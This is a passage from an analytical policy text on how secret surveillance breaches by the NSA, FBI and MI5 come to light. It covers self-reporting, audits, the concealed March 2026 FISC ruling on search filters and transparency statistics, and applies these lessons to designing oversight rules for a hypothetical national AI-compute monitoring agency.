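Notifying customers of each routine quarterly report would be less practical, because all 2,000 of them would receive the same letter four times a year. They should know from the start that their provider files these reports. They would need an individual notice only if an official had looked up their history, and that notice could wait until the inquiry was over.

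## How do overseers find out that the rules were broken?

Overseers usually find out from the agency itself. American and British agencies must report their own breaches, and they report many, including some that embarrass them. But officials can report a breach only if they recognize it as one and are willing to admit it. The NSA searched Americans' phone records improperly for almost three years before it told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). MI5 staff knew for years that the agency might be mishandling intercepted messages before the agency told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

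### The duty to report

The FISC's Rule 13 requires the government to correct false or incomplete statements to the court. The government must also report immediately if an agency has gone beyond what the court approved or broken the law while carrying out an order. In both cases, it has to explain in writing what happened, what it has changed, and what it proposes to do with any information it should not have.

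A requirement to report violations "immediately" is hard to enforce, so some programs set a fixed deadline. If the NSA learns that a Section 702 target is American or has entered the US, it must stop collecting and notify the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office within five business days. In August 2024 the NSA began moving these reports to a new computer system. Over the next three months it missed the deadline in 889 cases, compared with 63 in the three months before, according to the March 2025 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The judge ordered an update every 90 days until the NSA fixed the problem.

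In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act requires public authorities and telecommunications companies to report errors to the Commissioner. The government's codes of practice generally allow ten working days from when the authority establishes that an error occurred. An authority that is still deciding whether it made a mistake can therefore take much longer.

The Commissioner has to tell a person about an error that affected them only if it was a "serious error", meaning one that caused significant prejudice or harm, and if telling them is in the public interest. A breach of the person's human rights isn't enough by itself to make an error serious. In 2024, IPCO found no error that met this test under any of the powers it oversees. If an agency unlawfully read a person's messages, that person might therefore never hear about it unless they had suffered some further harm.

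### What the NSA told the court

When the FISC approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, it let NSA analysts search them only with numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA was also comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of these, about 11%, had met the court's standard. The NSA argued that the court's limit applied to archived records and not to new records as they arrived.

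Judge Reggie Walton rejected that argument. He concluded that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and from March 2009 the NSA needed the court's approval for each number unless someone's life was in danger. The NSA then reviewed the whole program and reported further breaches. In September it regained the power to approve numbers itself.

In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA was collecting more internet traffic than judges had understood. Some traffic travels in bundles, such as a screen showing several emails from one inbox. If one message in the bundle mentioned a target, the NSA often had to take the whole bundle. Its analysts examined a random sample of 50,440 items by hand, and from the results Judge John Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of messages a year between people inside the United States.

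Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. In October 2011 he ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA wrote stricter rules, which he approved in November.

One of the new rules barred analysts from searching this traffic for information about Americans. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had broken the rule much more often than it had disclosed. The NSA's inspector general and compliance staff had found the searches, but officials had not mentioned these findings at a hearing earlier that month. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

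Collyer postponed her decision on the yearly certifications while the government looked for a solution. She approved them in April 2017, after the NSA gave up "abouts" collection, which gathered messages that only mentioned a target. Her most useful power here was to withhold an approval the government needed.

### The FBI's improper searches

Justice Department auditors, who check samples of searches in FBI field offices, uncovered much of the FBI's misuse of Section 702 data. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports a total of more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. FBI staff searched for the messages of protesters, crime victims and, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

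Many of the mistakes came from a default setting in the search software. FBI staff often search several databases at once, and until 2021 the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. That summer the FBI made staff opt in instead. Searches about Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second, according to PCLOB. The new default explains only part of that fall, because one user's large batches of searches about a Russian cyber threat accounted for most of the first-half total.

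In a 2022 opinion, the FISC called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" and warned that it might have to limit how many FBI employees could use the data. But the court kept approving the program. The FBI tightened its rules in stages, and Congress wrote most of the changes into law in 2024.

Later audits found far fewer problems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported in March 2025 that 171 of 19,364 searches checked in 17 field divisions, or 0.9%, had failed the legal standard. The failure rate varied widely between divisions. In one division 46 of 396 searches failed, or 11.6%, while auditors found no failures in two others.

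### A filter that ran searches

The audits missed one way of searching. The FBI's software had a filter that listed everyone in contact with a chosen surveillance target. An agent could then select a person on the list and read that person's messages. Some of these people were Americans. The 2024 law required agents to record their reasons for such searches and get a supervisor's approval, but agents using the filter did neither.

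Justice Department overseers learned about the filter in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center. The court knew about the filter by September, when it ordered the government to report whether using it counted as a search. On February 7, 2025, the department conceded that it did. When an agent selected a person, the software ran a new search using that person's account. The department had no historical data to check whether those searches had been proper.

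By March 10 the FBI had shut off the filter, on the department's instructions. It promised to notify the court if it decided to turn the filter back on.

Accounts differ about what happened next. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), relays a WIRED report that the FBI restored the filter after the Justice Department approved changes. The Brennan Center describes a second, similar tool. The Volokh Conspiracy mentions only that the department now counts using the filter as a search. These accounts could all be true if they describe different tools or different months, but no public document shows what happened.

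### The ruling of March 17, 2026

The FISC addressed filters again in a ruling that is still secret, although the legal deadline for releasing it has passed. The public knows about the ruling mainly from press reports. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the New York Times obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to Congress. According to the talking points, the judge had objected to filters and ordered the agencies to "re-engineer" them.

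IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that, according to the Times, the judge treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search of that person. The ruling reportedly covers tools at the NSA and CIA as well as the FBI. The judge still approved another year of collection.

Some news stories have confused this ruling with another classified opinion. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden was referring to that other opinion when he warned about a hidden interpretation of the law.

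The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling* (2026) cites an April report in the Times that the Justice Department was appealing the filter ruling. IBTimes UK found no public outcome as of October 27. The agencies may have rebuilt the filters, or they may have permission to keep using the old ones until the appeal ends.

If the press accounts are right, the judge had reason to do more than order repairs. The government had conceded a year earlier that one filter ran searches, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by the problem. But stopping all collection over a fault in the search software would have deprived the agencies of a great deal of intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans. The judge could have suspended the filters immediately and approved the rest, and perhaps the secret order does something like that.

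### What a 99% compliance rate leaves out

Two days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. The figure covers searches that the FBI had identified as concerning Americans and the Justice Department had then reviewed. If the FBI did not log its use of a filter as a search, nobody could count it as a violation.

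FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that searches were more than 99% compliant "per the FISA Court itself", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The court's March 2025 opinion contains a similar figure, but that figure came from Justice Department audits of logged searches.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agency logs 3,000 searches, of which 99% are proper. Its staff also make 1,000 searches with an unlogged tool, and only 80% of those are proper. The true compliance rate is

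$$\frac{2{,}970 + 800}{4{,}000} \approx 94\%,$$

but the agency can honestly report 99%.

Labeling errors cause a smaller version of the same problem, because a search wrongly labeled as not concerning an American can miss the review that searches about Americans receive. According to PCLOB, at least three people now review each search that the FBI labels as concerning an American. In a quarterly report from December 2024, the government counted 2,275 FBI searches about Americans and 56 searches that staff had wrongly recorded as not concerning an American.

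Strict rules for logged searches may also push staff toward other methods. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. Reading by hand is slow, but it avoids the forms, approvals and audits that apply to searches.

The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier had stopped. But he also found that the FBI's internal audit office was short of staff, and IBTimes UK reports that he could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

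### MI5's stores of intercepted data

In February 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner, then Sir Adrian Fulford, that it might be breaking the rules on data it had obtained under warrants. MI5 had put the data in a computer system without reliable controls over who could read or copy it and when it would be deleted. Fulford sent inspectors for a week in March and concluded that MI5 had held data in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way.

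Judicial Commissioners had been approving MI5's warrants on the assurance that it handled the resulting data lawfully. Documents from a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty showed that MI5 staff had known of the risks for years. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had been breaking the law since late 2014 and should have told ministers and commissioners. It also criticized the Home Office for not asking questions when warning signs appeared. But the tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

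MI5 reported the breach itself, which supporters of self-reporting can cite in their favor. The weakness of self-reporting is delay, since staff who find a fault in a computer system can describe it to their managers as a "compliance risk" for a long time before anyone has to call it a breach.

### Does a rising count mean more mistakes?

British intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office attributes much of the rise to better checking. MI5 began auditing the reasons its staff give for examining large personal datasets, and its reported errors involving those datasets rose from 43 to 113. Most were typing mistakes in the details of a person under investigation. At GCHQ, errors in bulk interception rose from 38 to 75 after staff reported more and the agency reviewed more of its own work.

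Together these two categories rose by 107, while the total rose by 111, so IPCO's explanation is plausible for most of the increase. MI5's surveillance cameras show how checking raises a count and makes an agency's record look worse. MI5 found one camera that staff could still access after permission had ended, then looked for others and found 10 more cases.

A rising error count can also be a sign of trouble. Errors at the National Crime Agency, which investigates organized crime, rose from 18 to 47. The agency found some of them by examining old cases, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office also found poor training and staff who ignored guidance. At the end of 2024 new errors were still being reported at the same rate, and the Commissioner raised the matter with the agency's head.

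To judge whether a rise in reported errors comes from better checking or worse conduct, an overseer can ask when each error happened and whether the agency changed how thoroughly it looked for errors. The agency is probably improving if most of the errors are old and the number of audits has doubled, but probably not if the errors are recent and the number of audits stayed the same.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, because a table could list a failure affecting millions of records as a single error, alongside a mistyped phone number. In November 2020, a coding mistake in an FBI software update stopped the automatic deletion of some emails and chats. The FBI improperly kept 72,391,011 items, and its staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted.

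### Who noticed first?

| Breach | Who noticed it first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list, 2009 | Justice Department lawyers | The court approved each number for about six months |
| NSA searches about Americans, 2016 | NSA's inspector general and compliance staff | The NSA gave up "abouts" collection |
| FBI searches, 2020 to 2022 | Justice Department auditors | New software settings, later new laws |
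| FBI filter, 2024 | Justice Department overseers | The FBI shut it off, then reportedly restored it |
| MI5 data stores, 2019 | MI5 staff | Inspections; a tribunal ruling in 2023 |
| Companies' voluntary disclosures to MI5, 2023 | IPCO's inspectors | The government dropped the rule |
| False evidence about Agent X | A journalist with recordings | An investigation by IPCO |

People inside the government noticed most of these breaches first, partly because they had the access and partly because a table can only list breaches that someone noticed. The FISC judges discovered none of the American breaches themselves, but they often refused to accept the government's first explanation. In December 2024, for example, the government sent the court a "final" notice concluding that an automated NSA search system was lawful, but the judge found the evidence insufficient and demanded more.

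Officials have been much better at reporting broken rules than at questioning how they interpret the rules. The NSA decided that comparing new phone records with a list was not a search of its archive, and the FBI did not treat filtering as searching. In both cases, staff could follow every reporting procedure and still report nothing, because under their agency's interpretation no rule had been broken.

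Self-reporting is also of little use when leaders want to keep the overseer out. Most FISC judges learned from newspapers that President Bush had let the NSA bypass their court.

### Reporting breaches of compute rules

A compute law should list the incidents the agency must report, so officials have fewer definitions to argue about. The deadlines below are examples for the invented country.

| Incident | Example | First report due |
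|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized search | An official looks up a company without approval | 5 working days |
| Leak of a trade secret | A customer's chip numbers reach a competitor | 24 hours |
| Use for another purpose | Officials consult the reports when judging a bid for a government contract | 5 working days |
| Late deletion | Software fails to remove entries after two years | 5 working days |
| False statement to a judge | An application gives the wrong number of chips | 1 working day |

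The deadline should run from when an employee has good reason to suspect a breach, even if lawyers haven't yet agreed that it was one. The first report could be a single paragraph, with a full account due within 30 days. A leak needs the shortest practical deadline because the company may be able to limit the damage, for example by changing its plans or warning investors. The agency should tell the company and the overseer at the same time. Under Britain's test, the company might first have to wait for someone to decide whether the harm was "significant".

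The law also needs a broad definition of a search. Goitein, the Brennan Center lawyer, told The American Prospect she wants Congress to cover any attempt to find or open an American's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". A compute law could likewise cover any action that brings up information about a particular company, whether an official types its name, clicks on it in a list or scrolls through a spreadsheet.

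The database should write the log itself rather than leave it to the official. It should record who opened each entry, when, with which tool and under which approval, and send a copy straight to the overseer so that nobody at the agency can edit it. An engineer could then test the log in an afternoon by opening 20 entries with every available tool and counting the new lines. If a filter opened 20 companies' files but added only one line to the log, the engineer would have found the same problem the FBI had.

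When it is unclear whether a tool complies with the rules, the agency should switch it off until the overseer decides. American officials have resisted this. In October 2024 the government told the FISC that suspending the NSA's automated search system would "significantly degrade" its reports. A compute agency could make the same complaint about a tool that detects attacks in progress, and a judge could let the agency keep using the tool if its use is fully logged. Briefly suspending searches of the quarterly reports would do little harm.

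Inspectors should sometimes arrive without warning. If officials know the date of an audit, they can fill in missing reasons for searches the night before. The overseer's copy of the log would make surprise checks easy, since an inspector could pick 30 of the previous day's searches and ask the officials to explain them the same morning.

These audits would also measure how well the agency reports its own mistakes. Suppose inspectors check 500 of the year's 3,000 searches at random and find 20 improper ones, of which the agency had already reported 15. That suggests the agency reports about three quarters of its improper searches. With only 20 cases, the true share could be from about half to nine-tenths, but this estimate is still more informative than the number of reports alone. If the agency reported more incidents the next year and inspectors found fewer unreported ones, the overseer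 could reasonably treat the higher count as progress.

Penalties can discourage the reports that overseers rely on to find violations. At the FBI, the bonuses and promotions of field office leaders depend partly on their office's compliance record, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. An agent involved in an improper search immediately loses access to the data, even if the cause was a typing mistake. These rules give staff a reason to hide mistakes as well as to avoid them. A compute agency could retrain people who promptly report an honest mistake, and reserve dismissal and prosecution for those who search for private gain or hide what they did.

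## What can the public learn about secret monitoring?

People outside government can usually learn how often agencies use secret powers, and sometimes how judges have interpreted the law. But they learn it late, often from documents the agencies have edited. The longest current delay is in publishing the March 2026 ruling on Section 702, which the US government should have released by September 13 and was still keeping secret on December 4.

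| Source | Duty to publish | Who decides what to leave out | Recent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US yearly statistics | Yes | The intelligence director's office | 3 months after the year ended |
| FISC opinions | Yes, if legally significant | The intelligence director, with the Attorney General | 178 days in 2025; more than 260 days so far in 2026 |
| IPCO's annual report | Yes | The prime minister, after consulting the Commissioner | Almost 12 months after the year ended |
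| INSLM's reports | Yes | Mainly the Monitor | Up to 15 sitting days after delivery |
| US companies' reports | No | The company, within legal limits | Usually at least 6 months for FISA orders |

### Yearly statistics

The US intelligence director began publishing surveillance statistics in June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks. Congress made a yearly report mandatory in 2015 and has since required it to include more figures. ODNI (2026) released the report for 2025 on April 1. These are some of its main figures.

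| What ODNI counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 (estimate) | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans used by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| FBI searches about Americans | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| FBI searches about Americans to meet duties to disclose evidence in court cases | 113 | 1,081 |
| American identities the NSA revealed at another agency's request | 12,873 | 24,487 |

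Some of these numbers are hard to interpret without an explanation. The figure in the last row almost doubled, but ODNI attributes the rise to a single intelligence report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, a reader might think officials had suddenly become much more interested in Americans.

The units can also mislead. ODNI's summary describes the FBI's total as "queries" in one place and "query terms" in another, but an agent who looks up the same name ten times has used one term and run ten queries.

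### The FBI's search count

A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, adds FBI totals of 119,383 searches about Americans for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023. It labels all four totals, for 2022 through 2025, as calendar-year figures. But Nextgov, describing an FBI letter to Congress, dates the 2024 and 2025 totals to December 2024 and November 2025, so the FBI's reporting year may run from December to November. A one-month difference would barely affect the trend.

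The fact sheet highlights a 94% drop in the count since 2022, but the count rose by about a third from 2024 to 2025. ODNI calls this increase slight, which is accurate only relative to the totals of earlier years.

The FBI's letter gives another figure that makes the rise less worrying. In 2024, 38% of the searches returned any Section 702 information, and in 2025 only 28% did. That works out at

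$$5{,}518 \times 0.38 \approx 2{,}097 \quad\text{and}\quad 7{,}413 \times 0.28 \approx 2{,}076$$

searches with results. The FBI searched more often in 2025 but found something about as many times as before.

These figures all omit unlogged searches, such as those FBI agents made with the software filter. The Justice Department had conceded that using the filter counted as searching before ODNI published its 2024 total of 5,518 in spring 2025 and Newsday (2025) reported a "steep decrease".

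CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports a dispute about how much the uncounted filter searches matter. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says they clearly met the legal definition and the FBI chose not to count them. Glenn Gerstell, the former NSA general counsel, replies that most would probably have been proper, because agents were narrowing the results of searches that already complied with the rules. He concedes that nobody has the data to check. His argument also has a gap, because a good reason to look at a foreign target's messages isn't always a good reason to read those of one particular American.

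The missing searches cast more doubt on the recent rise than on the earlier fall. The count rose by 1,895 in 2025. If agents made that many uncounted filter searches in 2024, and the FBI counted the same number in 2025, the whole rise could come from better records. The fall between 2023 and 2024 would disappear only if agents made about 51,600 more uncounted searches in 2024 than in 2023, which is possible but much less likely.

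When an agency starts counting something new, it should publish the total under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. If it has lost the data needed for earlier years, it should say so beside the number.

### Court opinions

For most of the FISC's history, the government decided whether outsiders could read the court's opinions. In a July 2012 letter, ODNI (2012) cleared a few sentences about the opinions for release and called doing so an "exceptional step". The Intercept (2016) cites a Brennan Center finding that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013 were still secret.

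Since 2015, the Director of National Intelligence has had to review each FISC opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, in consultation with the Attorney General, and publish as much of it as practicable. The director can black out sensitive passages, or publish a summary if even an edited opinion would harm national security. In 2024 Congress limited each review to 180 days.

The public has no other firm right to these opinions. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see them, but the FISC rejected this in March 2020. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*.

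Even heavily redacted court opinions can reveal violations that a yearly total of searches would not show. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* describes two opinions that disclosed, among other violations, an improper search for information about a sitting state judge.

The FISC approved the 2025 certifications on March 18, and ODNI released the opinion on September 12, two days before the 180-day deadline. ODNI (2025) says it consulted the Justice Department, FBI, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center about what to redact. It removed details about targets, techniques and technology, but published the legal analysis.

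These agencies therefore helped decide what the public could read about the agencies' own mistakes. Officials are not allowed to use secrecy to conceal violations or avoid embarrassment, and ODNI says it checked for this. Congressional committees and the PCLOB received the classified opinion, so a few outsiders could compare it with the public version, but they couldn't publish the hidden passages.

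### The ruling that missed its deadline

The March 17, 2026 opinion reportedly objected to the agencies' search filters. Wyden (2026) told other members of Congress on April 13 that the opinion had found "major compliance problems" and that the government should declassify it before they voted on renewing Section 702.

At the end of April he agreed to support a 45-day extension after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for the opinion's release. In their letter, the leaders said only that they expected release within 15 days, though Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes the deal as guaranteeing it. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden later complained that the administration had ignored the senators' May 15 deadline.

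In July Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected the opinion to be released before the statutory deadline. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on September 24 that it had not been. On October 26, according to IBTimes UK, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and a written explanation naming the officials responsible, both by November 6.

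The privacy group EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) on November 24 under the Freedom of Information Act. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ODNI had agreed in October to handle EPIC's request quickly, then stopped answering its emails. If EPIC wins, a judge can make ODNI respond, but the act still lets the agency withhold properly classified passages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the order was still unpublished on December 4, 82 days after the deadline.

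There may be innocent reasons for some of the delay. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing the ruling, and three people led ODNI between March and July. But the government could at least have published a summary, since the agencies apparently had time to explain the program's benefits to the public. According to IBTimes UK, WIRED found that officials issued seven fact sheets about Section 702 in March, none of which mentioned the court's findings.

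The deadline was also too late to help legislators. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, so even a release on time in September would have come three months after the votes. A compute law should require publication within 60 days of a ruling, and at least 30 days before any vote to renew the power. The judge could write a short public summary alongside the secret opinion. If the government missed the deadline, the court would release the summary after giving officials a last chance to object to particular words.

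### Overseers' reports

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act requires the Commissioner to report to the prime minister every year. The prime minister must publish the report and present it to Parliament, but may remove passages that would harm national security or certain other public interests. The prime minister has to consult the Commissioner first and tell Parliament whether anything is missing.

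Sir Brian Leveson gave the prime minister his report for 2024 in July 2025. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025) is dated December 16, about five months later. The public therefore had to wait almost two years to read about events in January 2024. The report's account of the Foreign Secretary's refusal to hand over documents came out 17 months after the refusal, by which time he had left office.

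The report was still worth waiting for because it included information that totals can't provide, such as why officials had sent back requests for phone records and that inspectors had caught some authorities exaggerating urgency. A compute overseer could publish its main figures by March and the longer explanations in a later report.

Australia has a firmer timetable for publishing reports by its Independent National Security Legislation Monitor. The government must present the Monitor's public report to Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it. Only days when Parliament meets count, so this can still take months if the report arrives before a long break. The Monitor leaves operationally sensitive material out of the public version, and the government can't delay the rest while it prepares a reply.

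The PCLOB must also make its reports public as far as secrecy allows. The Volokh Conspiracy found the section on checking travelers in the board's April 2026 staff report "somewhat opaque" because of classification rules. But the report gave readers a clearer account of the FBI's filter than the yearly statistics did.

### What companies can publish

American companies don't have to publish anything about surveillance orders, and secrecy rules limit what they can publish if they choose to. Since 2015 the law has let them report their numbers in ranges. A company can report separate types of order in ranges of 1,000, or combine more types and use narrower ranges, down to 100. Figures on FISA orders must normally be at least six months old, and those in the narrowest ranges at least a year old. A company may have to wait even longer to report its first order about a new product or service,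 so that targets don't learn that the government has started monitoring it.

These rules explain the odd range that Heim and colleagues cite for Microsoft, between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts in 2022. Adding four ranges of 500, such as 0 to 499, gives a range 1,996 wide.

Company reports can be more informative about the types of data at risk. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple's report lists photos, email and device backups among the things a FISA order can require. In response to a recent subpoena in an ordinary criminal case, the messaging service Signal provided only the dates an account was created and last connected, because it had nothing more. A cloud provider could likewise tell customers whether it keeps minute-by-minute power readings, and for how long, without mentioning any government demand.

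The American ranges would be too wide to be useful for compute monitoring. If each of the invented country's 30 providers reported "0 to 99", the public couldn't tell whether the agency had made 30 demands or almost 3,000. The providers should instead give the overseer their exact numbers privately. If those numbers add up to 150 and the agency reports 120, the overseer has 30 demands to investigate. If the totals match, the overseer can publish the figure with more confidence.

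### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret. ODNI argues that adversaries who learn an agency's methods can change their behavior to avoid detection. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that he had been frustrated when officials released success stories to win support for Section 702, because the stories revealed what the NSA could do.

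A compute agency would have the same problem with its classifiers. If it announced that it looked for steady power use above a certain level, a developer could vary its power use or split the work among several data centers. But the agency could publish how many customers it flagged and how many of them it flagged wrongly, which were 118 and 99 in the earlier example. The public would then know how often the agency suspects the wrong company, without developers learning how to avoid being flagged. Publishing how many disguised training runs the agency misses, however, might encourage people to try disguising theirs.

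Companies also have secrets that deserve protection. A rival that knew when a developer had doubled its chips could guess when the next model would come out and rush to release its own. Delaying publication reduces this risk because the compute used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a leading system will use about $2^4 = 16$ times as much after two years, so the size of an old training run will be much less useful to a competitor.

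### Which compute figures are safe to publish?

Counts of the agency's actions are generally safer to publish than measurements of companies' activities. The table uses figures from the invented country and assumes annual publication.

| Figure | Example | How to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Providers that file reports | 30 | Exact number |
| Customers in the reports | 2,000 | Rounded to the nearest hundred |
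| Demands for one customer's records | 150 | Exact number, with how many the overseer refused or changed |
| Searches of the reports | 3,000 | Exact number, with how many companies they concerned |
| Technical inspections | 12 | Exact number and refusals, but no breakdown by industry |
| Cut-off orders | 3 | Exact number, how many were emergencies and how many judges upheld |
| Compliance incidents | Varies | By type, with the number of companies affected |
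| Chips used for large training runs | 100,000 | Withhold for two years, or longer if a company could still be harmed |

The last row is dangerous because so few companies train large models. Suppose three developers use 50,000, 45,000 and 5,000 chips, and the agency publishes the total of 100,000. The second developer can subtract its own chips and learn that the largest has at most

$$100{,}000 - 45{,}000 = 55{,}000,$$

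which is only 10% above the true number. If the smallest developer dropped out, the other two could work out each other's figures exactly. National statistics offices withhold some business totals for this reason.

A breakdown of the figures can identify a company even when the total does not. A report of twelve technical inspections reveals little, but "one inspection of a drug company" might identify the company if only one drug company in the country rents enough chips to be monitored. A monthly count of cut-offs could also identify a customer whose website went offline that month.

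Figures about the agency's own conduct should still be exact, even when they are small. Statistics offices often replace small numbers with "fewer than five", but that would hide the difference between an overseer that refused no requests and one that refused four. That difference matters when there are only 12 inspections a year. Publishing a single refusal doesn't identify the company as long as the overseer leaves out the company's industry and the date.

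Compensation for emergency cut-offs needs more care. In the earlier example, the government owed a customer $1.6 million in rent for a 20-hour interruption. If the overseer published both figures for that case, anyone who knew the price of $2 per chip-hour could calculate

$$\frac{\$1{,}600{,}000}{20 \times \$2} = 40{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

Being open about the agency's mistake would have revealed the size of the customer's training run. Publishing only a yearly total wouldn't hide it, because this one case accounts for almost all the rent paid that year. The overseer could publish the hours on time and the amount paid two years later, or sooner if the customer agreed. Legislators with access to secret files could see both figures immediately.
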